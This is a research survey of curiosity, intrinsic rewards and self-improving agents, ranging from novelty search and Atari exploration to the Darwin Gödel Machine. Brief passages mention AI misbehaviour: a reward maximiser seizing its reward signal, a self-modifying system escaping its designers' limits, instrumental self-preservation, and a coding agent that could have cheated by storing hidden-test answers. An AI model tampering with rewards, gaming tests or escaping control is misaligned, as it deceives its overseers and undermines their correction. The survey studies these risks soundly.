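In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) argues that Bayesian updating, the adjustment of probabilities in light of evidence, can choose among existing guesses or refine them but can't produce a new one. He also argues that a search for understanding has no objective fixed in advance, and that people create and revise their objectives as they search. Chess programs, by contrast, have improved by focusing ever more narrowly on moves likely to win. A general intelligence could choose the most interesting move over the winning one, or invent a new game. Deutsch expects creativity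 forced in a single direction to cope badly with unforeseen difficulties.

David Deutsch has described human thinking as primarily a matter of choosing motivations. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test in which a future model solves quantum gravity and explains how it did so and why it picked that problem. Deutsch said he would find that convincing, according to The Decoder's article *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

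Deutsch is right about updating, but an agent with a fixed goal can also produce new guesses by varying old ones or combining them at random, and keep those that help it reach the goal. AlphaGo's surprising strategies show that a system can produce new ideas without valuing novelty.

His point about objectives is harder to answer, since AlphaGo never adopted an objective outside Go. A fixed goal can lead an agent to adopt new objectives, as when a theorem prover takes up a branch of mathematics that nobody mentioned, because it might help with the proof. But once the prover decides that the branch won't help, it has no reason to continue, while a curious mathematician might spend another ten years on it. If useful ideas often look useless at first, as advocates of novelty search believe, this is a serious handicap.

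Deutsch's account of prehistory complicates his case, however. He thinks our ancestors could create new ideas for hundreds of thousands of years but made almost no progress, because their cultures punished deviation and people used their creativity to imitate their elders faithfully. If so, a mind capable of curiosity can sustain improvement only if the people around it let it use what it finds.

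### When the calculation takes too long

An agent that had thought of every relevant question would still have to work out which ones to pursue. AIXI does this perfectly, but no computer can run it, and even a simplified, computable version would take far too long to decide anything. Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, in *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, therefore start from the limits on a real machine's energy, time and input. They count input as scarce because a machine can't observe the whole world at once and has to choose where to look.

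They argue that a machine should have a built-in motive to make better use of all three. For input, this means compression. If a machine records 1,000 flashes of a lamp and notices that they alternate between red and green, it can replace the record with a short rule. They define curiosity as the drive to seek observations that will let the machine shorten its records further, with a reward proportional to how fast the records shrink.

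They favor this drive for a practical reason, which is that a curious machine fills gaps in its knowledge before anyone gives it a task that requires the knowledge. This is sensible only if the world is regular enough for earlier discoveries to be useful later, which they think is a reasonable assumption. The machine explores only during "play", when it has no goals left or doesn't know how to achieve them, and not during "work". They say a human should stay near the off switch during play.

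Steunebrink and colleagues had in mind AERA, a control system described in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013). AERA built and revised its own models of the world while pursuing goals its designers gave it. The paper reports that a prototype learned to hold real-time conversations with people by watching others do so, and calls the process recursive self-improvement. AERA had no curiosity drive. It built new models when a prediction failed or when it reached a goal unexpectedly, so it learned from surprises but didn't look for them.

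Steunebrink and colleagues concluded that AERA lacked a way to explore, and they proposed adding curiosity. The machine would test models it was unsure of, delete those that failed, and compile the reliable ones into faster code. They expected it to learn and reach its goals faster, but they reported no experiment comparing the system with and without the drive. AERA is therefore some evidence that assigned goals can support self-improvement, but it doesn't show how much curiosity would add. AERA also could not have replaced a curiosity drive with a calculation, because Nivel and colleagues barred it from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, fearing that it might escape the limits its designers had set.

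### A policy of cheap investigation

Yudkowsky and Soares answer both difficulties by arguing that an agent doesn't need to put a value on each question separately. It can study past cases in which information turned out to be useful for reasons nobody foresaw, then adopt a general policy and refine it as it sees what works. For example, it might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but look at a discoloured patch of ground only when this takes little effort.

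Suppose an agent has looked into 200 minor oddities and spent a minute on each. It learned nothing useful from 198 of them, but the other two each saved it five hours. It has gained 600 minutes for the 200 it spent, so it should look into the next oddity as well, even if it has no idea what it will find. If estimating whether a one-minute look is worthwhile takes two minutes, the agent also saves computation by looking without estimating first.

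The policy is least reliable when discoveries are rare and very valuable. If one oddity in 10,000 leads to a discovery worth 50,000 minutes, each look is worth five minutes on average and the agent should investigate. But after 200 looks, it has a 98 per cent chance of having found nothing, and it may well conclude that looking is a waste of time. To avoid this mistake, it would need evidence from elsewhere, such as the history of science, whereas a curious agent would keep looking without it. Curiosity has an advantage here, but only if investigating what the agent finds interesting leads to valuable discoveries.

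Research on animals suggests that this policy differs from curiosity. Psychologists once disputed an influential theory that animals explored only because exploring had led to food or safety in the past. Under some conditions, hungry rats preferred exploring an unfamiliar space to eating, and monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues recount in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The most useful evidence was that the chance to explore stayed attractive without any further pairing with food. If an animal values something only because it predicts food, the attraction fades once the food stops coming.

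The same test would work on an artificial agent. An experimenter could arrange for investigations to keep producing new information that no longer helps with the task. An agent following a policy should cut back once it notices, while a curious agent should continue for as long as there is something to learn. The two should also differ just before a deadline, as they do on the last pull of the lever. The difference is real, but an observer can see it only when learning no longer helps with the task. This happens almost immediately if the task is short and narrow, but if the goal is broad and has no end date, almost anything might prove useful eventually, and the observer might wait a very long time to see a difference. An agent that follows its policy out of habit, without ever checking whether investigating still helps, is curious for all practical purposes.

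### How selection for one thing produced curiosity

Evolution selects for reproductive success and nothing else, yet it produced animals that explore for the sake of it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used simulations to study how this could happen. They distinguished an agent's reward from its fitness, the score for its whole life. They then searched for the reward function r that gives the highest average fitness across a range of environments:

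r* = arg max E[F(h)],

where h is the history of a life spent learning from r, and F(h) is its fitness. In their experiments, fitness depended only on eating. The obvious choice would be to reward the agent for eating and nothing else, and the question was whether some other reward would lead it to eat more.

Singh and colleagues put an agent in a small grid with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but once the agent opened it, the agent had only one time step to eat before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. Of the 54,000 reward functions they tried, the best one rewarded a hungry agent more for opening a box, even an empty one, than for most other actions. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and had already learned to open them when food arrived. Agents with the best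 purely food-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. But some reward functions made agents so eager to open boxes that they didn't take the time to eat.

Selection can also turn means other than curiosity into ends. In another of their simulations, drinking did not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best food-based one included a penalty for thirst. As before, too large a penalty was harmful, because the agent drank when it should have been eating.

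Singh and colleagues later found a much larger effect in a foraging task. A bird moved through three short corridors, with a worm hidden at the end of one of them. After the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The reward could include a bonus for novelty, equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Singh and colleagues compared three birds over lives of 10,000 steps:

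| What the bird received reward for | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
| Mostly novelty, with a little for eating | 408.7 |

The bird that cared only about food did worst because it planned as if its current observation told it everything relevant about the world. It kept expecting worms where it had found them before, and got stuck. The novelty-seeking bird's bonus pushed it to move on. A bird that knew the layout and remembered which corridors it had checked wouldn't need the bonus. It could eat about 1,150 worms by planning for food alone, nearly three times as many as the novelty-seeking bird, after accounting for the moves between corridors.

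Singh and colleagues similarly conclude that a major function of intrinsic reward is to compensate for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a poor model of its surroundings. They quote an argument by Samuelson and Swinkels that an agent which fully understood its world would do best by trying only to maximise its number of descendants, but that an agent without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate things such as food and sex. This supports what Yudkowsky and Soares say about a superintelligence and what Steunebrink and colleagues say about machines with serious limits. But no real agent understands its world fully, so the practical question is how good an agent's planning has to be before a curiosity drive stops helping.

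The best reward also depends on the environment. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation in which agents are born, reproduce, pass on their rewards and die. When food was scarcer and moved around periodically, evolution produced smaller rewards for movement. When there was too much food, the rewards stopped evolving. So selection for a single outcome can produce agents that value other things, but not always the same things.

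These simulations also show why "any goal" and "curiosity" are not strict alternatives. The search selected rewards only by how much the agent ate, and it produced an agent that valued novelty. Developers who select models only for success at tasks could also produce curious models without intending to. But Singh and colleagues included novelty among the features that the reward could use, so their result shows that selection can favour a curiosity drive when one is available. It is weaker evidence that selection would invent one.

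### Agents that want only to know

Laurent Orseau designed a knowledge-seeking agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. It has no teacher and receives no reward for any task. Most agents have to divide their time between exploring and using what they already know, but Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that his agent avoids this dilemma because exploring is its goal. He also argued that knowledge is hard to fake. An agent that maximizes reward might seize control of its reward signal, but a knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by planting information for itself to find, because it already knows what it planted.

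Orseau acknowledged that the early version could get stuck on random static, much like agents rewarded for surprise. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) corrected this with an agent that values an observation by how much it changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. In the lever example, this agent gains about 0.88 bits of information from the first pull of the right lever and none from later pulls. If a lever gave 0 or 1 at random, with odds the agent already knew, each result would be unpredictable, but the agent would learn nothing from it and so would have no reason to pull the lever.

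Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent eventually learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids traps it could never escape, even though a trap where nothing ever changed would be very easy to predict. This looks a lot like self-preservation, and the agent values it only as a means to further knowledge. So the general instrumental argument applies to curiosity as it does to other final goals. But Orseau's agents are as idealised as AIXI, so they provide no direct evidence for Csaky's claim that a curious agent will want to expand its own abilities.

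Even a pure knowledge seeker may eventually stop exploring, because once it can predict the results of all its possible actions, none of them would teach it anything. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a comparable limit for an agent with an ordinary goal, a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying different kinds, along with any technology that had the slightest chance of helping, and then spend the rest of time eating the best one it had found. This agent stops exploring when further discoveries would no longer make the cheesecake noticeably better, even if much remains to be discovered. Reaching that point might take a million years with a goal this large, while an agent that only has to prove one theorem could reach it within a week.

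## Experiments in simulated worlds

Agents can also get stuck long before they run out of useful things to learn. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman (2015) argue that this usually happens to people and programs that pursue an ambitious objective. They accept that objectives work well for modest aims, such as making a factory 5 per cent more efficient, but argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal often look nothing like it. The Wright brothers needed an engine, for example, but nobody had invented the first engine with aeroplanes in mind. They also recount that the microwave oven originated in 1946, when Percy Spencer noticed that a magnetron, a tube that powers radars, had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Someone who judged ideas by their resemblance to an oven would have had no reason to work on radar.

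If they are right, a goal can give an agent a reason to improve itself and still lead it into a dead end. Simulated worlds are a good place to test this because researchers can change what they reward and nothing else.

### Selecting for novelty

An evolutionary algorithm tries out a population of programs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. "Best" normally means closest to an objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, instead selected programs for behaving differently from earlier ones, a method they call novelty search. The novelty score of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours seen so far:

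ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

The comparison behaviours μ₁ to μₖ come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were highly novel when they appeared. Suppose k = 3 and we describe a robot's behaviour by the place where it stops. If the three nearest stopping places are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the robot scores 2. If it stops in an unexplored corridor, 8, 9 and 10 metres from the nearest three, it scores 9, even if the corridor leads away from the exit.

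Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. One version of the search scored networks by how close the robot finished to the goal in a straight line, another rewarded only novelty, and a third selected networks at random. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, so a successful robot first had to pass through places with much worse distance scores.

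| Selection rule | Medium maze solved (of 40 runs) | Hard maze solved (of 40 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Most novel | 40 | 39 |
| Random | 21 | 4 |

Novelty search was also about three times as fast in the medium maze, averaging 18,274 trials against 56,334 for the distance score. In the hard maze, the distance score was no more useful than random selection. A score based on distance along the corridors would have guided the search correctly, but a designer would already need to know the route to write one.

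Novelty search worked less well without boundaries. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search using the distance score. A robot outside the maze could be novel just by wandering off in a slightly different direction.

The results also depended on which differences counted as novel. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search treated robots on opposite sides of the goal as identical, and it solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. So the choice to compare stopping places had given the search some human knowledge about mazes. But the search didn't need a very precise description, since it did about as well with each robot's final position alone as with 200 recorded positions.

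In these experiments, a selection procedure outside the robots' networks favoured novelty. The networks only steered, so no robot was itself curious. An agent that wanted to get through a maze, and knew that mazes can be misleading, could use novelty search to do so and stop once it got out.

### Rewards for surprise

Intrinsic reward builds the search for novelty into the training of a single agent. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the agent's prediction error for this. At time t, the agent sees an image xₜ, takes an action aₜ and predicts what it will see next. Its reward is the squared error of the prediction:

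rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².

Here φ is a neural network that condenses an image into a shorter list of numbers, and f is the agent's prediction of that list.

A reward for learning progress instead measures how much the prediction improves:

rₜ = (error before learning) − (error after learning).

A coin toss shows the difference between rewarding prediction error and rewarding learning progress. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss. An agent rewarded for prediction error could collect that 0.25 forever by tossing the coin, while one rewarded for learning progress would get nothing more once it had settled on 0.5. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), learning progress was the first proposed solution to the noisy-television problem.

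Burda and colleagues nevertheless tested the simpler reward because it was easy to use on a large scale. They trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari video games. The agents never received the score or a signal that a game had ended. They still outscored random play in 70 or 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on the choice of φ. One agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict. When a curious agent controlled both paddles in *Pong*, its rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

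Random play is a weak baseline, yet the curious agents sometimes did worse than it in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity worked as well as it did because game designers arrange levels to guide players through the task. If so, the designers supplied much of the direction that a score would otherwise provide, and we should expect curiosity to work less well in a world not designed for players.

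They also tested curiosity alongside a task. An agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received a reward only if it reached the room farthest away. Without an added reward for curiosity, the agent did not find the goal in any trial, so it got no reward to learn from. With the added reward, it usually learned to reach the goal every time.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and let the agent change the channel at random. Each new channel surprised the agent, which slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

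### Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which the player explores rooms, collects keys and avoids deadly obstacles. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, which made it a standard test of exploration. For this game and five others, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a curiosity reward that was meant to ignore chance events. They set up a neural network with random weights that never changed, and trained a second network to predict its output. The agent's bonus for seeing an image x was

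r = ‖g(x) − h(x)‖²,

where h is the fixed network and g is the predictor. Neural networks usually predict better on images similar to those they have already seen, so an unfamiliar room gives a large error. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor doesn't have to guess the result of a chance event. Burda and colleagues preferred this to learning progress, which took too much computation to measure at scale.

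They compared it with a prediction-error bonus and with no bonus at all:

| Game | Random-network bonus | Prediction-error bonus | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
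| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

If improvement requires curiosity, removing the curiosity bonus should stall progress. This happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Venture*. But removing the bonus made little difference in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and none of the agents found any positive reward in *Pitfall!*.

The prediction-error agent did worse in *Montezuma's Revenge* than an agent with no curiosity because it was drawn to an outcome it couldn't predict, much like a noisy television. The experimenters had set the game to repeat some actions at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't know whether its next step would take it into the next room. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms.

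The random-network bonus had limits too. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate reward for opening doors nearby. The agent did this only rarely, by chance. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus was enough for exploring the consequences of short-term decisions but not for coordinating decisions over a long period.

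Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suspect that such dangerous moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach. The agent was still seeking novelty, but this behavior seems unlikely to make it more capable.

### A program that sets its own problems

The agents in these games depended on somebody else's world to surprise them. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, instead designed a program that invents its own next problem. It starts with a simple problem solver and searches for two things at once, a new task and a change to the solver. It accepts a pair only if it can show that:

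1. the old solver cannot do the new task;
2. the changed solver can;
3. the changed solver can still do every task the program has accepted before.

The program then starts again from the new solver. Because it first tries pairs that are simple and quick to check, it tends to choose tasks just beyond its current ability.

Suppose the solver can add two-digit numbers. If its method already works for three-digit numbers, adding those doesn't count as a new task. Multiplication might count, and so might adding two-digit numbers in half the time. Speedups like this matter most for self-improvement, because the program gets credit for making itself more efficient even if no one has asked it to add anything.

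PowerPlay is perhaps the clearest design for improvement without an external goal. Schmidhuber compares it to a baby that experiments with moving its fingers and later uses the skill to get food. But his three conditions don't require a task to be useful, so a solver could meet them by learning one arbitrary puzzle after another. It therefore matters a lot whether the skills carry over to problems people care about, and Schmidhuber says he hopes they will.

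The program also spends much of its time checking that it hasn't lost old skills. A solver made of separate parts can reduce this work, because after changing one part the program only has to retest the tasks that use that part. This favours changes that are easy to check, which may not be those that would improve the solver most.

PowerPlay therefore supports both the view that self-improvement needs curiosity and the view that the drive to improve comes from outside the program. The program searches for new problems without being given a task, but only because Schmidhuber wrote a loop that requires it to. Each round changes the solver but not the rules for accepting a change.

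### Playing to win

Other systems improved greatly on extrinsic reward alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo. It was given the rules of a game, started by playing at random and learned only from games against itself.

For each position, AlphaZero's neural network gives a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the final result. A search then uses these to look ahead, and produces its own probabilities π for the moves. After the game, the result z is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or 1 for a win. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

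(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term improves the network's estimate of who will win. The second brings its move probabilities closer to the search's, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. The updated network then plays the next games, so AlphaZero's opponent is always about as good as it is.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was playing better chess than Stockfish, a world-champion program. The fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it won 90 games against the champion program Elmo, lost 8 and drew 2.

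AlphaZero received no reward for novelty, but its designers built in exploration by adding random noise to the move probabilities and making the search favour moves it had tried less often. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that sustained improvement doesn't need an intrinsic reward, but not that a goal will produce exploration on its own.

AlphaZero's improvement was recursive in the limited sense that a stronger player produced better games to learn from, but AlphaZero never got better at designing a way to learn. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. That generality was in the training method. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and nothing the chess player learned went into the Go player.

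### Hide-and-seek

Chess might be a special case, because its rules contain so much for a player to discover. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents in a much simpler game, hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received 1 point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost 1 whenever a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team received any reward for touching the objects.

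At first the seekers just chased the hiders, who ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders needed only 10 million more games to learn to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies after this. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

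Baker and colleagues also compared competition with training on intrinsic rewards. They judged that competition led to behaviour more like human skills, such as using tools, and that it might work better in more complex worlds. They then tested the agents on abilities such as memory, navigation and construction. On several tests, training in hide-and-seek helped more than training with intrinsic rewards or starting from scratch, but the differences were not drastic. The results suggest that competition can replace curiosity, but they are only modest evidence that it works better.

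Besides a goal and an opponent, this progress required a varied enough world and a training method that could make use of it. When the experimenters varied the starting layouts less, fewer of the new strategies appeared. When they updated the agents on much smaller batches of experience, training never reached the stage where hiders defended against ramps.

### Exploring in order to exploit

AlphaZero's designers built in its exploration. More recent work has examined whether an agent can learn to explore from its task reward alone. The question matters because *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) had concluded that curiosity mechanisms are essential to learning and development, and particularly useful when rewards are rare or misleading.

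Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained an agent only to maximise its task reward, with no bonus for trying new things. They proposed that it would explore anyway under three conditions:

1. The same task recurs, so information from one attempt is useful in the next.
2. The agent remembers its earlier attempts.
3. Training gives an action credit for rewards that come much later.

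The agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which they fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent events. In one test it chose among three levers with unknown odds. In another it crossed a small grid called Frozen Lake, where it had to find a goal without falling into holes. The same levers or grid stayed in place for 30 attempts on average, after which new ones appeared. Rentschler and Roberts then removed the conditions one at a time. In their results, 0 is the average score of a random agent and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the answer:

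| Condition | Three levers | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| A new task after every attempt | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Very short memory | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| No credit for rewards in later attempts | About the same | 0.41 |

With all three conditions, the agent did better on the levers than Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.61. In the grid, it visited many squares in its first few attempts and later concentrated on routes to the goal. In some trials it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring. Stopping would be consistent with the value of information if a better route isn't worth looking for, but the agent would also miss a shorter route worth having.

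Unexpectedly, the agent in the lever experiment kept exploring even when training gave it no credit for later rewards. Rentschler and Roberts think the model was doing something like Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible payout for each lever and pulls the lever with the highest draw. A lever the agent knows little about will sometimes get a high draw, so the agent tries it even without a goal of learning about it. They acknowledge that they have no theory to establish this explanation. In Frozen Lake, where a plan takes several steps, credit for later rewards did help.

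Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the levers change after every pull, even an ideal agent can do no better than chance, so we can't tell from the score of 0.04 whether the agent stopped exploring or had nothing to gain from it. The agent also learned from records of random actions, and the experimenters filled its memory with random play before each test, so it never had to make the first discoveries itself, as an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* would have to.

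Still, the experiment shows that training on a task alone can produce behaviour that looks curious, so leaving out intrinsic rewards may not prevent exploration. A language-model agent that works on many related problems and keeps a record of them meets the first two conditions, although Rentschler and Roberts caution that their results may not hold for more complex tasks.

### Where the harder problems came from

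An agent can keep improving only if it keeps meeting problems that are hard enough to teach it something but not too hard to solve. AlphaZero and the hide-and-seek agents got these problems from opponents that improved along with them. The curious Atari agents got them from level designers, and PowerPlay got them from its rule for accepting tasks. In novelty search, the problems got harder as the robot ran out of easy behaviours. Once it had reached every nearby dead end, it could do something new only by going farther. Rentschler and Roberts kept supplying new tasks, but these were no harder than the old ones, and their agent learned to explore but did not keep becoming more capable.

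Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness offers a way to ask how long such growth lasts. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. A system may stay open-ended for only a limited time, and whether it is open-ended at all depends on the observer. A student of aerospace engineering might find a series of new aircraft designs both novel and learnable. A mouse couldn't learn from them, and an alien who knew far more about aircraft might not find them new.

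AdA is an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. A program kept choosing tasks from which AdA was likely to learn, and AdA acquired more and more skills. But the novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks were not rich enough and the agent's neural network was not large enough.

POET, another of their examples, changes the problems as well as the agents. It pairs each agent with a terrain, makes small changes to the terrains, and sometimes moves an agent from one terrain to another. Skills learned on one terrain then help on another, and agents eventually cross terrains that direct training couldn't teach them to cross. But POET can generate only certain kinds of terrain, so it will run out of new problems once its agents can cross all of those.

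None of this requires the agents to be curious. Programs outside the agents generated AdA's tasks and POET's terrains, so a designer can build the search for novelty into the environment and give the agent only a task.

Hughes and colleagues claim that a superhuman system, meaning one that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks, must be open-ended. They point out that people gained their own knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't be endlessly novel to an observer who has learned everything in it. A large enough dataset might in principle contain everything a superhuman system needs, but they doubt anyone could collect it efficiently in advance, because people seldom record how they arrive at their discoveries.

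This is a strong argument that a system needs new experience to keep making discoveries, but it is less convincing as a claim about every superhuman system. A system could outperform people at every task on a long list, stop improving, and still be superhuman at those tasks. AlphaGo also showed that an open-ended system need not contain a curious agent.

Intrinsic rewards don't guarantee lasting growth either. Belikov (2026) reviews the main kinds in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* and finds that each has characteristic ways of failing. One of them, empowerment, rewards an agent for having control over what happens next. In a grid where an agent can move up, down, left or right, it has four equally available futures from a central square, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, and fewer futures from a corner. An agent with this reward wouldn't necessarily seek ever more power,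 because it could stay in a small area with plenty of options.

Belikov proposes future experiments that combine several intrinsic rewards and make resources scarce, so that an agent can't settle into a routine. If this worked, the pressure to keep changing would come partly from the environment, which would make it harder to attribute the agent's changes to curiosity alone.

None of the agents in these experiments tried to gain an ability it could use outside its game. The seekers came closest when they learned to ride boxes, which the designers hadn't expected, but they did this only to find hiders. The experimenters also penalized agents 10 points for going too far outside the play area.

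This is weak evidence that agents with narrow goals stay narrow, because these agents had no way to do anything else. AlphaZero could choose only legal moves. A better test would let a chess program use part of its clock time to improve its own search, and reward it only for winning. If it did so in long games but not in short ones, that would be much better evidence for the instrumental argument than winning games.

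## Programs that rewrite their own code

Unlike AlphaZero, a coding agent can change itself. It consists of a language model and a surrounding program that sends the model instructions, gives it tools and runs its commands. The surrounding program is ordinary code, so an agent that can edit code can edit this program too. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that repeatedly edit themselves in this way, and have removed parts of them to find out what keeps the improvement going.

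### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a trial. Their system starts from one simple agent, which can run commands and overwrite whole files, and repeats five steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
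3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and dozens more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it goes into the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

Only the surrounding program changes. The language models inside the agents, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, stay the same throughout.

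The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of working children it already has. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has seldom used. An agent that solves half the tasks starts with a weight of 0.5. After ten children its weight is about 0.045, roughly the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20 per cent.

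Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it depends only on how many children an agent has. An exact copy of another agent would receive the full bonus until it had children of its own, whereas novelty search would give it no credit.

They ran the system on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems to fix in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent, and 38 per cent of the Polyglot tasks, up from 14 per cent. The best open-source agent that people had built around the same model solved 51 per cent of those SWE-bench tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

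The Polyglot figure is probably a little too high, because the search used only 50 tasks, and picking the best of many scores favours agents that did well by chance. On the full benchmark, performance improved from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The changes let agents view a few lines of a file at a time, replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task, from which a language model picked the best. The model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's hidden tests, so an agent might have cheated by storing answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of this.

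Some of the improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19 per cent for the original agent. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, scored only about one percentage point higher than the original when either version of Claude replaced that model.

### What the archive contributes

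Zhang and colleagues also ran three altered versions of the system:

| Version | How it makes the next agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any agent in the archive may modify itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The best agent so far modifies itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed improver | The original agent modifies any agent in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The newest working agent modifies itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

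The version without an archive made almost no progress, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence for open-ended exploration. But in that version each working agent replaces the one before it, however bad it is. Removing the archive therefore removes the ability to undo a mistake as well as the variety of the search, and being unable to return to a better agent could itself have hindered progress.

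The greedy version can always return to its best agent but never branches from a worse one, so it separates the two effects. On SWE-bench, the full system finished 27 points ahead of the version without an archive, and the greedy version finished almost 17 points ahead of it. On Polyglot, the leads were 24 and 16 points. Most of the archive's benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the best version, and the remaining 8 to 10 points from building on worse ones.

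The stepping-stone argument predicts those remaining points. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, so a greedy search would have abandoned them.

The evidence for this smaller effect is fairly weak, however. On Polyglot, 8 points is four tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues give only one figure for each altered version. All versions also ran for the same number of rounds, but their budgets differed. A SWE-bench run without an archive or with a fixed improver cost about $10,000, less than half the cost of a full-system run.

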